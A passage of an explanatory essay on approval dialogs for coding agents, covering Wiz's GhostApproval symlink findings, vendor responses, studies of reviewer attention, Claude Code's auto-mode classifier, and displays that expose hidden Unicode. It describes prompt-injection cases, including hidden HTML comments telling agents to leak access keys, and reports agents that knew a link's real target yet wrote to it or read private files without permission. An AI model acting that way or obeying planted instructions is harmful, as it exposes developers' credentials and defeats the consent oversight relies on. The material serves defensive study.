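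As with `npm test`, the copying test doesn't detect the problem, because someone who retyped the name from the dialog would open the same file as the agent. In the earlier notation, b is the edit in Ana's project and b′ is the same edit in a project where `settings.json` is an ordinary file. The two dialogs are identical, so R(b) = R(b′), but the edits change different files.

### GhostApproval

Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes tests, begun in February 2026, of six coding agents. A hostile project could lead each agent to a file outside the project through a link with an innocent name. One file in the demonstrations lists the keys that allow login to the developer's computer without a password. An attacker who adds a key to that list can later log in and run programs.

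| Agent | What the developer saw | When the agent wrote | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's name | After approval | Fixed on 22 May |
| Cursor | A diff with the link's name | After approval | Fixed on 5 June |
| Claude Code | A question with the link's name | After approval | Outside Anthropic's threat model, but newer versions warn |
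| Amazon Q Developer | An option to undo the change | Before the developer could answer | Fixed on 27 May |
| Windsurf | Buttons to accept or reject the change | Before the developer could answer | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Augment | No dialog | Without asking | Acknowledged, no fix |

Claude Code's dialog read "Make this edit to project_settings.json?", although the model had already described the file in its reasoning as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file". The models in Amazon Q and Augment also identified the real target, then wrote to it anyway.

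These remarks show that the information was available, but a dialog should not rely on them. A model may miss a link, or leave it out if it is following an attacker's instructions. The operating system can supply the canonical path without the model's help.

Augment had a similar problem when it read files. Wiz asked the agent whether a project contained any AWS access keys. The agent followed a link to a file of fake keys elsewhere on the computer and replied that the project contained a key. It had read a private file without permission, and a developer who believed its answer would have looked for the leak in the wrong place.

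Wiz identifies two weaknesses from the standard catalogue, CWE-61 (following a symbolic link to a place the program should not reach) and CWE-451 (misrepresenting critical information in the interface). An agent can have either weakness without the other. Augment wrote through links without displaying anything, so it had no dialog to correct, but in Antigravity an accurate dialog would have given the developer a real chance to refuse.

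According to Wiz, the developer using Cursor saw the link's name and clicked Accept, but *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a write without approval. Cursor tried to work out the canonical path before writing, but if that failed, it used the original path and continued. If a program can't determine where a write will go, it should stop or tell the user.

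All of this comes from demonstrations, and Wiz reports no attack on real users.

### Agents that write before they ask

In Windsurf, the Accept and Reject buttons appeared after the agent had changed the file. Wiz describes the dialog as an undo mechanism rather than a gate, and Amazon Q worked similarly. Even an accurate display would not have prevented the write, because the developer could press Reject only after it had happened.

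Undoing a change restores the file but may not reverse the effects the change has already had. If the agent adds an attacker's key to the login list and the developer takes five minutes to press Reject, the attacker has five minutes to log in. Removing the key afterwards does not remove anything the attacker installed.

For ordinary code, it helps if the agent writes a change before asking for approval, because the developer can then run the changed program before deciding whether to keep the change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests checkpoints that let people reverse unwanted effects instead of catching every problem in advance. But people can only reverse effects they know about, and the study found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

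A sensible compromise might be to allow provisional changes inside the project and require approval for anything outside it. This rule would need exceptions for project files that can cause commands to run. AWS's notice about the Amazon Q flaw, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), describes a separate fault that could make commands in a project's configuration files run automatically when someone opened the project. An agent that edits such a file may therefore also cause commands to run.

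### How the companies responded

Google, AWS and Cursor each treated the problem Wiz reported as a vulnerability and released a fix 12 to 14 weeks after the report. AWS attributes its flaw to a missing check on symbolic links and says version 1.69.0 of the underlying software corrects it. Most users receive that version automatically.

On 24 February, Augment acknowledged the report it had received and promised an update. Windsurf's developer, Cognition, received a report on 2 March but did not acknowledge it until 23 June. Neither company had released a fix when Wiz published its findings on 8 July.

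Anthropic replied within a day that the case "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the set of attacks the product has to withstand. It reasoned that the user had confirmed they trusted the folder when starting Claude Code, and had then approved the edit. It closed the report as "Informative".

Wiz later noticed that by version 2.1.173, Claude Code worked out where links led and warned users before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic at first declined to comment on whether the report had prompted this. On 7 July it told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report, as a result of an internal review. It added that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

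Anthropic's dates answer the suggestion that it rejected the report and then quietly acted on it, but they don't explain why Wiz saw a dialog without a warning. Wiz's table of results lists version 2.1.42 of Claude Code, which is newer than the version that Anthropic says introduced the warning. Perhaps the warning did not appear in the case Wiz tested, or the screenshots came from a different version than the one in the table.

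Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions. Wiz praises Google's response and criticises some of Google's competitors. The timeline gives some support to the praise, though AWS responded about as quickly and Wiz praises it too.

The warning may not have reached every version of Claude Code. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026), a Korean news article from November, reports that a researcher found the VS Code extension still showed only the link's path in version 2.1.322. The terminal program now shows the real destination. The extension has more than 30 million installations.

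According to the researcher, Anthropic again closed the report as informative, replying that the approval dialog was a sufficient safeguard by itself and that the details it displayed were not part of the security control. This goes further than Anthropic's reply to Wiz. If the details don't matter to security, a person could answer the dialog's question equally well without them.

According to Anthropic, the extension now starts in automatic mode, as the terminal program does. The misleading dialog therefore mainly affects people who choose to approve edits themselves, presumably because they want to be careful. Automatic review avoids the problem only if the reviewing model receives the real destination.

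### Whether the approval counts as consent

Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* presents the dispute as a design question the industry has not settled. Wiz calls Anthropic's position coherent and doesn't claim to have the final answer.

There is a good practical case for that position. A hostile project can do harm in many ways, most simply by running its own code when the developer starts the tests, and no dialog can warn about all of them. Someone who declares a project trustworthy has already given up much of their protection. A company also has to limit what it counts as a flaw in its product, or every bad result of a user's decision would qualify.

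However, most people who trust a folder mean to trust the files in it, not to expose their login keys in another folder. The researcher who examined the extension asked why Claude Code requests approval to follow links if trusting the folder already covers them. A folder can also change after someone has trusted it. If an attacker steals a colleague's account and adds a link to a shared project, the developer receives the link the next time they update their copy.

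Anthropic has treated other problems with links as vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describe cases where Claude Code could use a link to reach a file that the user had explicitly blocked. GCVE's *Sandbox Escape via Symlink Following Allows Arbitrary File Write Outside Workspace* describes a write that the user was never asked about. In those cases the user had either refused access or had no chance to refuse it. In GhostApproval the user gave approval, so Anthropic's distinction holds only if that approval covered the file that changed.

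AWS classed the fault as a failure to enforce a trust boundary, even though the automatic commands described in its notice could run only if the user had agreed to trust the project.

Suppose a decorator notices that a stranger has moved the sign from the study door to the nursery door, and asks the homeowner only, "Shall I paint the study now?" The homeowner's yes does not cover painting the nursery. Letting a stranger move the signs may have been careless, but the homeowner did not thereby agree to have the nursery painted.

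The same distinction applies to the GhostApproval dispute, where Anthropic's argument is strong on responsibility but weak on consent. A developer who opens an unknown project and declares it safe may share responsibility for what follows. But they have not consented to a change in their login keys, because the dialog described a change to the project's settings.

A defender of Anthropic could reply that every dialog leaves something out. If any omission invalidated consent, no approval would be valid, since nobody approving `npm test` knows everything the tests will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. For example, an edit that is harmless alone can complete a harmful series of steps.

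A dialog can't predict every consequence of an action, which limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. The question "Make this edit to this file?" is partly about which file will change, and the operating system can determine that almost instantly. Most developers would refuse if they saw that a supposed settings change would let a stranger log in. If the dialog omits the real target, the user's answer is meaningless on the very point the dialog raises. By contrast, users can at least know that a dialog doesn't show what a test suite might do.

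Even if the dialog had shown the real path, some people would probably have approved it without reading it. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of the Kiro coding agent approved 97.1% of permission requests in a one-week sample. But an accurate dialog would have given users the chance to refuse the real path, which the developers in Wiz's demonstrations did not have.

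### What Wiz recommends

Wiz recommends that agents follow every link before displaying a prompt, so that the dialog shows the canonical path. This takes very little effort, but a program that does it only once can still write to the wrong file, because the destination can change between the check and the write. CodeAnt AI's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code on macOS. The program has to confirm when it writes that the file is still the one the person approved.

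Until an agent does this, a cautious user can run `realpath` in a terminal to print the canonical path of the file in the dialog, as the researcher who examined the extension suggests. Few people will do that for every edit, and the result can become outdated in the same way.

Wiz also wants an explicit warning when the real file is outside the project. It argues that a write to the login keys should look very different from a write to a local settings file. The warning helps because a long canonical path is easy to skim, and a reader may not know which folders are sensitive. But Ana would see it whenever an agent edited her shared settings, and would soon learn to ignore it. An agent could let her exempt the shared settings folder and keep the warning for all others.

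For the most sensitive files, it may be worth requiring people to authenticate themselves rather than just click yes, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests for high-sensitivity decisions. The paper rejects asking for consent to everything, because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading.

The remaining recommendation is that an agent never write to disk before the user explicitly authorises it. Agents would then no longer make a change first and ask for approval afterwards, but developers would lose the convenience of trying out a change before accepting it. An agent could preserve some of that convenience by making the change in a temporary copy of the project.

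All three recommendations are easiest to apply to an agent's own editing tool, because each edit includes the path of the file it will change. A terminal command may change files that don't appear in its text, so a reviewer may have no path to check before it runs. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch and what it will change. For a command, this requires software that can work out the effects in advance or observe them in a safe environment.

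## What reviewers notice and how warnings affect them

A preview of an action's effects protects only developers who read it. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, published in November 2026, reports survey evidence on how closely they read. The researchers surveyed 203 people who use coding agents but did not observe them working. They discarded another 380 submissions that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable.

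### Care with code and care with actions

The survey asked separately about the code that agents write and the actions they ask to take. About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful about access to the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved that way.

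Reviewers can take as long as they need with finished code, whereas a permission request interrupts a task and requires the developer to predict what will happen. This may partly explain why developers review the two differently. Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely at some requests, including those for destructive commands.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. People who know agents well may rely on watching them and stepping in. This explanation fits usage records cited in the study, which show that experienced Claude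 Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. Almost a third said they checked the file named in the request, which would not have helped against GhostApproval because the name was misleading. These figures are self-reported, and it can be sensible to approve a routine request without studying it.

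### Look-alike addresses and reordered code

The most useful experiment on look-alike characters concerns web addresses. In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (2019), Thao, Sawaya and colleagues showed 2,067 internet users in Japan 18 addresses, some genuine and some imitating well-known brands, and asked whether each was safe and why.

Three imitations looked exactly like the real address. Between 31% and 63% of participants called them unsafe, but nobody gave a valid reason. People seem to have judged by familiarity. 68% trusted the fake amazon.com, while 87% distrusted amazonaws.com, which belongs to Amazon. A fourth imitation differed very slightly in one letter, and four people (0.19%) could explain what was wrong. For seven cruder imitations, such as paypâl.com, an average of 16.6% could. People who knew more about security did better on the cruder ones, but a background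 in computing made no clear difference.

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers notice direction controls in code. Boucher and Anderson write that reviewers cannot perceive such flaws directly, but they tested compilers and code viewers, not people.

The nearest evidence concerns ordinary security flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a common, easily detected flaw. When the researchers told other developers that the change contained a flaw, many of them found it. Both groups had everything they needed to find the flaw on their screens, but the first group had no particular reason to look for it.

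### How repetition weakens a warning

A warning can supply that reason, but people respond less to it each time they see it, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarises brain-scan experiments in which activity in visual areas fell the second time people saw a security warning and kept falling with each repetition. Attention recovered after a break, and changing the warning's appearance helped counter the decline.

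Habituation to one message can also carry over to new messages that look similar, according to research cited in *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021). If an agent uses the same box to request approval for running tests and for deleting files, a developer who has stopped reading the test requests may not read the deletion requests either.

People overlooked and misunderstood permission requests long before coding agents. Thao and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Android phones in which only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app. Only 3% of the people in an online survey could answer every question about what the permissions meant.

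*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings on 303 people doing tasks such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an AI agent that an attack had compromised. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. Technical experts did slightly worse than others with each type of warning, though some of these groups were small. Interrupting people clearly helps, but three-quarters still noticed nothing, even though the session was too short for them to have seen the alert many times.

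### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%, about the same as for Kiro, and argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is catching harmful requests, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. If two of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer refuses those two and approves 99.8%. A reviewer who refuses 30 harmless prompts through impatience or misunderstanding and approves both harmful ones has a lower approval rate, 97%, despite preventing no harm.

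A high rate does show that prompts seldom change what happens. At 97%, people answer about 33 prompts for each one they refuse.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans, but they may reject one simply because they prefer a different design. Plans also give the reader more to judge. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in deployed products show only a raw command on a single line.

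### Two harmful prompts in a thousand

A better way to measure attention is to plant a harmful prompt and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

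The testers had none of their own work at stake, so developers might be more careful with their own files. The decline is consistent with habituation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

We can use these figures to estimate the effect of false warnings. Suppose again that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful, and that the harmful ones are equally likely to come at any point. Assume the reviewer has a 17% chance of noticing a harmful action in the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance after that. If the agent asks about every action, the reviewer's average chance of noticing a harmful one is (50 × 17% + 950 × 5%) ÷ 1,000, or 5.6%.

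| What the reviewer sees | Harmful actions shown | Chance of noticing each | Average number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 2 | 5.6% | 0.11 |
| 50 actions, including both harmful ones | 2 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 50 actions, after a filter has missed one harmful one | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |

Removing 950 harmless prompts triples the number of harmful actions caught. A filter that overlooks half the harmful actions still does better than asking about everything, because the reviewer is more alert to the remaining prompts. All the results are poor, however, since even a reviewer with only 50 prompts misses five out of six harmful actions.

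The benefit depends on the assumed drop in attention, which may not appear over a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to people for approval, and they blocked 54% of the seven. People in a third group first set their own rules for when the agent should ask for approval. They saw about 11 prompts each, and 40% of the excessive actions were stopped.

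Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful, though eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated reviewers who became less careful with each prompt, and found that the best policy depended on how quickly they tired. It concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

### Why Anthropic replaced most of the prompts

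*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every prompt uses up a little. Anthropic's automatic mode uses less of it by asking about few actions. Anthropic began making this mode the default on three subscription plans on 14 August 2026 and had extended the change to every plan by 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

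The company argues for automatic review partly on the grounds that many people were already avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of terminal users had made rules broad enough to allow practically any command. For these people, automatic review replaces little or no human review.

In automatic mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier model reviews most other actions, including commands and web requests. Its first stage is quick and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a misleading explanation can't influence it. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in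 a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

In tests described in the engineering post, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Claude Code sessions at Anthropic. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. Because there were only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for that kind of action could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

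Better classifiers will not remove all of this uncertainty, because people disagree about which actions are risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed with each other only moderately.

The classifier did far better than people in the test with the planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Having the testers check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943, because they refused just six that the classifier would have allowed.

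Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work.

Anthropic was testing its own product, though outside companies ran some of the other tests. In one of these, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it, down from 12%. The results support automatic mode as a replacement for the way most people answer prompts. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

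### Failures of attention and failures of information

A reviewer who approves a dangerous command in plain view wasn't paying enough attention. But if the screen shows an address that looks identical to the real one, or a file name that leads elsewhere without any sign of it, the reviewer lacks the information to catch the problem. In the earlier notation, R(b) = R(b′), so looking longer doesn't help.

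One way to distinguish the two is to tell reviewers that something is wrong and see whether they can find it. Many reviewers in the code-review experiment could find the problem when told there was one. The same hint would not have helped people shown the identical web addresses, because there was no visible difference to find.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems in 290 reports of incidents with agents. In 80, the agent acted under automatic approval, often because users were tired of answering prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files, as with `npm test`. The paper argues that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything, so missing information can also reduce attention.

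*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* measured how much reviewers can benefit from better information. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
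| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, for example that the agent had earlier copied private data into the file it was now trying to send. The last display added no facts but showed the reader how the relevant ones were connected. Only 20 people used each display, so the last display's advantage over the log could be due to chance.

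Even with all the facts on the screen, participants approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. Half of all the requests were harmful, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. In ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them.

Better information also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 1,000 prompts would take more than nine hours, about twice as long as with the short description. Few developers would accept that, so a detailed display is practical only if most actions can run without a prompt.

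## Displaying text so that nothing in it is hidden

Reviewers can judge only what they see, and ordinary displays leave out characters, cut off lines and make different letters look the same. A review view is a display designed for text from an untrusted source. It gives every stored character a visible form, so that readers can notice a problem without already suspecting one.

### Recovering the bytes from the screen

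A display is reversible if the original bytes can be recovered from it. In the earlier notation, this requires a procedure D that turns every picture R(b) back into its bytes:

D(R(b)) = b.

Two different inputs then cannot produce the same picture. If R(b) = R(b′), then D(R(b)) = D(R(b′)). Since D recovers the original bytes from their picture, the left side is b and the right side is b′, so b = b′.

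The Unix command `cat -v` can show two different files identically. It writes the escape character as `^[`, so a file containing that character looks the same as one containing a caret and a bracket. The command `vis` avoids this by putting a backslash before each replacement and doubling any backslash already in the text. NetBSD's *vis(1)* calls the result "unique and invertible", and a companion program, `unvis`, restores the file. One option turns off the doubling to keep the output closer to the original, but that output can't be reliably inverted.

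But D can be a program, and programs can detect differences that people miss. `vis` normally copies the letters of the user's language unchanged, so it may not mark a Cyrillic o. `unvis` will restore that letter correctly, but a person reading the output sees an ordinary o. A review view therefore has to make each difference easy to notice and understand.

According to daniel.haxx.se's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), James Fuller proposed a cleanup of some scripts to his colleagues on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. As a lesson, he replaced one letter in a web address with a look-alike, and no reviewer or automated check noticed. In a reproduction of the trick with an Armenian letter in place of a g, GitHub's diff marked the letter as changed, but the old and new versions looked identical.

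### Six steps from bytes to a review view

The program first decodes the bytes strictly, reporting any that do not fit the encoding. Many programs replace every invalid byte with the same symbol, so different files can look alike. The view also has to name the encoding, because D cannot turn é back into bytes without it. A Microsoft developer blog describes a file in which only the encoding had changed. Visual Studio listed the file as modified, but its diff reported "0 changes".

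Next, the program replaces control and invisible characters with visible labels. It is safer to label every character the program does not know how to draw than to rely on a list of known invisible characters. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 code points from Unicode's control and format categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. It found that 130 had no visible effect, but cautions that the result may depend on the program and the surrounding text. The test did not cover variation selectors, which belong to neither category.

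Labels can also distort the text they explain, because a symbol inserted into a Persian word can change how the letters around it join. The Unicode Consortium therefore suggests marking a zero-width non-joiner with a thin vertical bar drawn over the text, and omitting the bar where the character has its expected effect. For the rarer characters that control text direction, it prefers a prominent abbreviation to a code point number because few people can interpret the number.

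The third step is to order code by its structure, as described earlier. Each label has to count as a separate unit, or nearby Hebrew could move it away from the character it describes. The fourth step is to mark letters from an unexpected script and name the script. Marking works best on whole parts of words.

Wrapping comes fifth because labels make lines longer. According to *VIS(3)* in the BSD Library Functions Manual, programmers who use the `vis` functions must reserve four times the length of the original text. The view must also distinguish its own line breaks from those in the file. `vis` can fold long lines with a marker that `unvis` removes.

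Finally, the program states the total length and how much the reader has not yet seen. Since 30 October 2026, Claude Code has applied a strict version of this rule to its list of recently blocked actions. According to Anthropic, users can approve an action there only if they can read it in full, which they cannot do if the terminal is too short.

### One line in both views

Suppose a program prints a message saying it has saved some notes. The first word of the message is green, an invisible zero-width space splits the word "notes", and the "o" in "report" is Cyrillic.

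| Ordinary view | Review view |
|---|---|
| `Saved notes to report.txt` | `⟨green⟩Saved⟨plain⟩ no⟨zero-width space⟩tes to rep⟨Cyrillic o⟩rt.txt` |
| First word in green | UTF-8, 38 bytes, 35 characters, all shown |

The file stores 38 bytes, which decode without errors into 35 characters. The ordinary view shows 25 of these. Of the other ten, five form the code that turns the text green, four form the code that turns the colour off, and one is the zero-width space. The second step gives each colour code a single label and the zero-width space another.

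The third step changes nothing because the line has no right-to-left text. In the fourth, the program finds five Latin letters and one Cyrillic letter in "report" and marks the Cyrillic one. The line now takes up 68 characters, so it still fits on one line in an 80-character window. The note underneath shows that nothing is missing.

D reverses the display by replacing each label with the characters it stands for. This works only if each label stands for one exact sequence, so another code that also produces green would need a different label. If the text contains the characters `⟨green⟩` as ordinary writing, the program can double the first bracket, just as `vis` doubles a backslash.

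The ordinary view of this line is misleading, even though nothing in it is dangerous. A search for "notes" will not find the line, and typing "report.txt" will request a file that may not exist.

### A frame that the text cannot imitate

Displaying text accurately doesn't help if the text can include a fake version of the interface. A graphical program can put the text in its own box and keep the buttons outside it. In a terminal, the text and the interface are both made of characters, so a file can contain a fake prompt, with a border and the words "Scan complete. Allow?"

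The program can solve this by beginning every row of outside text with a coloured bar in the margin. The text cannot reach the margin once the second step has disabled cursor movements and the fifth has put the program in charge of wrapping. A false question then appears beside the bar, so the reader can see that it belongs to the file.

Names need stricter treatment because programs often print them in menus and titles, outside any such margin. Since an update on 14 October, Claude Code has ignored skills (packages of instructions for the agent) whose file names contain hidden or direction-changing characters. In the same update, Anthropic replaced the session's name with its ID in the command that the program prints at exit for resuming a session, so that nothing in the name could run when a user pasted the command.

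The display should also stay in place while someone is reading it. Claude Code used to let a new permission prompt cover the one a person was reading, but it now shows the oldest prompt first.

### Whether to reject, escape or warn

A program that finds a suspicious character can reject the text, escape the character (show a label in its place), or leave the text unchanged and warn the reader.

| Policy | Right-to-left text | Emoji | Names in many languages |
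|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Bans controls that some lines need to display correctly | Blocks combined emoji and some flags | Blocks some correct spellings |
| Escape | Accurate, but labels interrupt reading | Splits one picture into several | Can separate joined letters |
| Warn | Readable, with frequent alarms | Readable, with frequent alarms | Readable, if the tool knows the language |

After Fuller's lesson, the curl project set its automated check to reject every character outside basic English text, apart from a short list of exceptions and a few exempt files. This was fairly easy because most of curl's files already complied. A project with Persian documentation could not adopt this rule.

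Since 26 October, Claude Code's JSON output, which other programs read, has escaped invisible format characters by writing them as code points. A program that reads the output still receives the original text. A person would find Persian tiring to read this way, so the Unicode Consortium's thin bar is better for prose.

Warnings leave the text readable but are hard to tune. Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) introduced highlighting for invisible and look-alike characters. The next release, *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022), stopped highlighting characters from supported languages. A month later, Visual Studio Code (2022) also exempted characters whose neighbours were visibly from another script, to reduce false alarms. Some false alarms remained, and in *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, Halonen (2024) advised other users of Lean, a language for writing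 mathematical proofs, to turn off the look-alike warning because it put boxes around common symbols.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched the README files (introductory pages) of two million popular GitHub projects for invisible Unicode characters. They found them in 1,777 files, about one in 1,125, and almost all of these had a legitimate reason, such as emoji or Persian spelling. One file contained an invisible instruction telling any agent that read the page to praise a certain contributor's work. Most reviewers would therefore rarely see a warning about invisible characters, and when they did, the text would almost always be harmless.

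Some programs delete suspicious characters without telling the writer or the reader, which is worse than any of the three policies. Deleting a non-joiner can turn one Persian word into another.

The best policy depends on the text. Rejection suits shell commands, because they seldom need invisible characters. Claude Code already refuses commands in skills if they contain raw control characters, and shows where those characters are. Labels suit other text that a person must approve. For everyday editing in several languages, people will probably tolerate only a warning limited to characters with no expected effect.

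### The same text for the person and the model

The text a reviewer sees may differ from the text an agent receives. Nakibly and Babo describe a case in which a maintainer and an agent "read two different documents". In July 2026, someone posted what looked like an ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. The report's source contained a hidden HTML comment with an instruction for the project's agent to copy an access key to a place from which it could leak.

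The researchers found 43 such attacks among about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, then replayed them against five models in a simulation. Only the smallest model obeyed any, and it did so eight times. It obeyed none when the researchers removed the HTML comments first. But removing the comments also deletes the notes that projects leave for their own agents, which made up two-thirds of the 2,281 hidden texts for AI found in those posts.

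HTML comments matter more here than invisible characters. Of the 107 README files with hidden text for AI, 105 hid it in HTML comments, so a view that labels every invisible character but shows only the formatted page would miss nearly all of the hidden text.

If a filter cleans only the person's copy, the person approves harmless text while the model also reads what the filter removed, as happened with jqwik. If it cleans only the model's copy, the model's description won't match the actual file. In the worked example, a filter might replace the Cyrillic o with a Latin one before the model reads the line. The model would then give the location of the notes as "report.txt" and fail to open them. If asked whether the line contained anything unusual, it would answer no, because its copy contained only the Latin letter.

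Parts of a command can be hidden from the software that checks permissions as well as from the person approving it. *Claude Code v2.1.223 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists a fix for each problem in the same August release. One covers commands whose parts could be hidden from the permission checks, and the other covers commands in which tabs or invisible characters hid parts from the approval dialog. Fixing only one would have left the person and the software evaluating different commands.

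The rule also applies to what the person sends back. In Anthropic's Cowork cloud sessions, until November, add-on code called a hook could replace a user's answer or an approved plan before Claude read it. Anthropic changed this so that Claude reads the originals.

The simplest way to keep the copies the same is to create the labelled text once and give it to both readers. If the model edits that text, the program can use D to convert the labels back to characters before saving, so a Persian word keeps its non-joiner.

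A reasonable objection is that labels could make a hidden instruction easier for the model to follow. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) gave five models, all since superseded, trivia questions that contained invisible instructions to answer differently. The models followed these instructions at most 1.1% of the time without hints or a tool for running code, but the most susceptible did so 98% to 100% of the time with both. Labels that spelled out a hidden sentence would decode it for the model.

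They would also show the hidden message to the person, though perhaps too late if the model had already acted. Hidden messages tend to be easy to notice once labelled. In one of Graves's two encodings, a 12-character message took up 96 invisible characters. A program could show both the person and the model the label "96 invisible characters" and reveal the characters only if the person chose to. That first view would not be reversible, but it would show how many characters were missing.

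### What tools show without being asked

Visual Studio Code comes closest to a review view by default. In folders that the user has not declared trustworthy, it highlights everything outside basic English text, in addition to its usual marks. But it doesn't wrap long lines unless the user turns this on. The marks were also off for Markdown documents when they were introduced, and many instruction files for coding agents are in Markdown.

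GitHub recommends opening files that trigger its banner in an editor such as Visual Studio Code, but someone who opens a Markdown instruction file there may need to change the settings before the hidden characters appear. The curl project reports that Gitea, another code-hosting site, highlights a look-alike letter in a proposed change. GitHub told the project in May 2025 that it was working on a fix for its own diff.

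`vis` and `cat -v` show control characters only to people who run them. An administrator who already distrusts a log may run them, but a developer answering an agent's question has to rely on what the approval dialog displays.

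## What digital signatures and cryptocurrency wallets teach

Banks, lawyers and cryptocurrency owners faced misleading approval screens long before coding agents existed. Their mistakes can be expensive because a digitally signed contract or payment may be impossible to take back.

A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one byte of the file has changed. But the signature covers only the file's bytes, not the image on the screen that the signer reviewed before signing.

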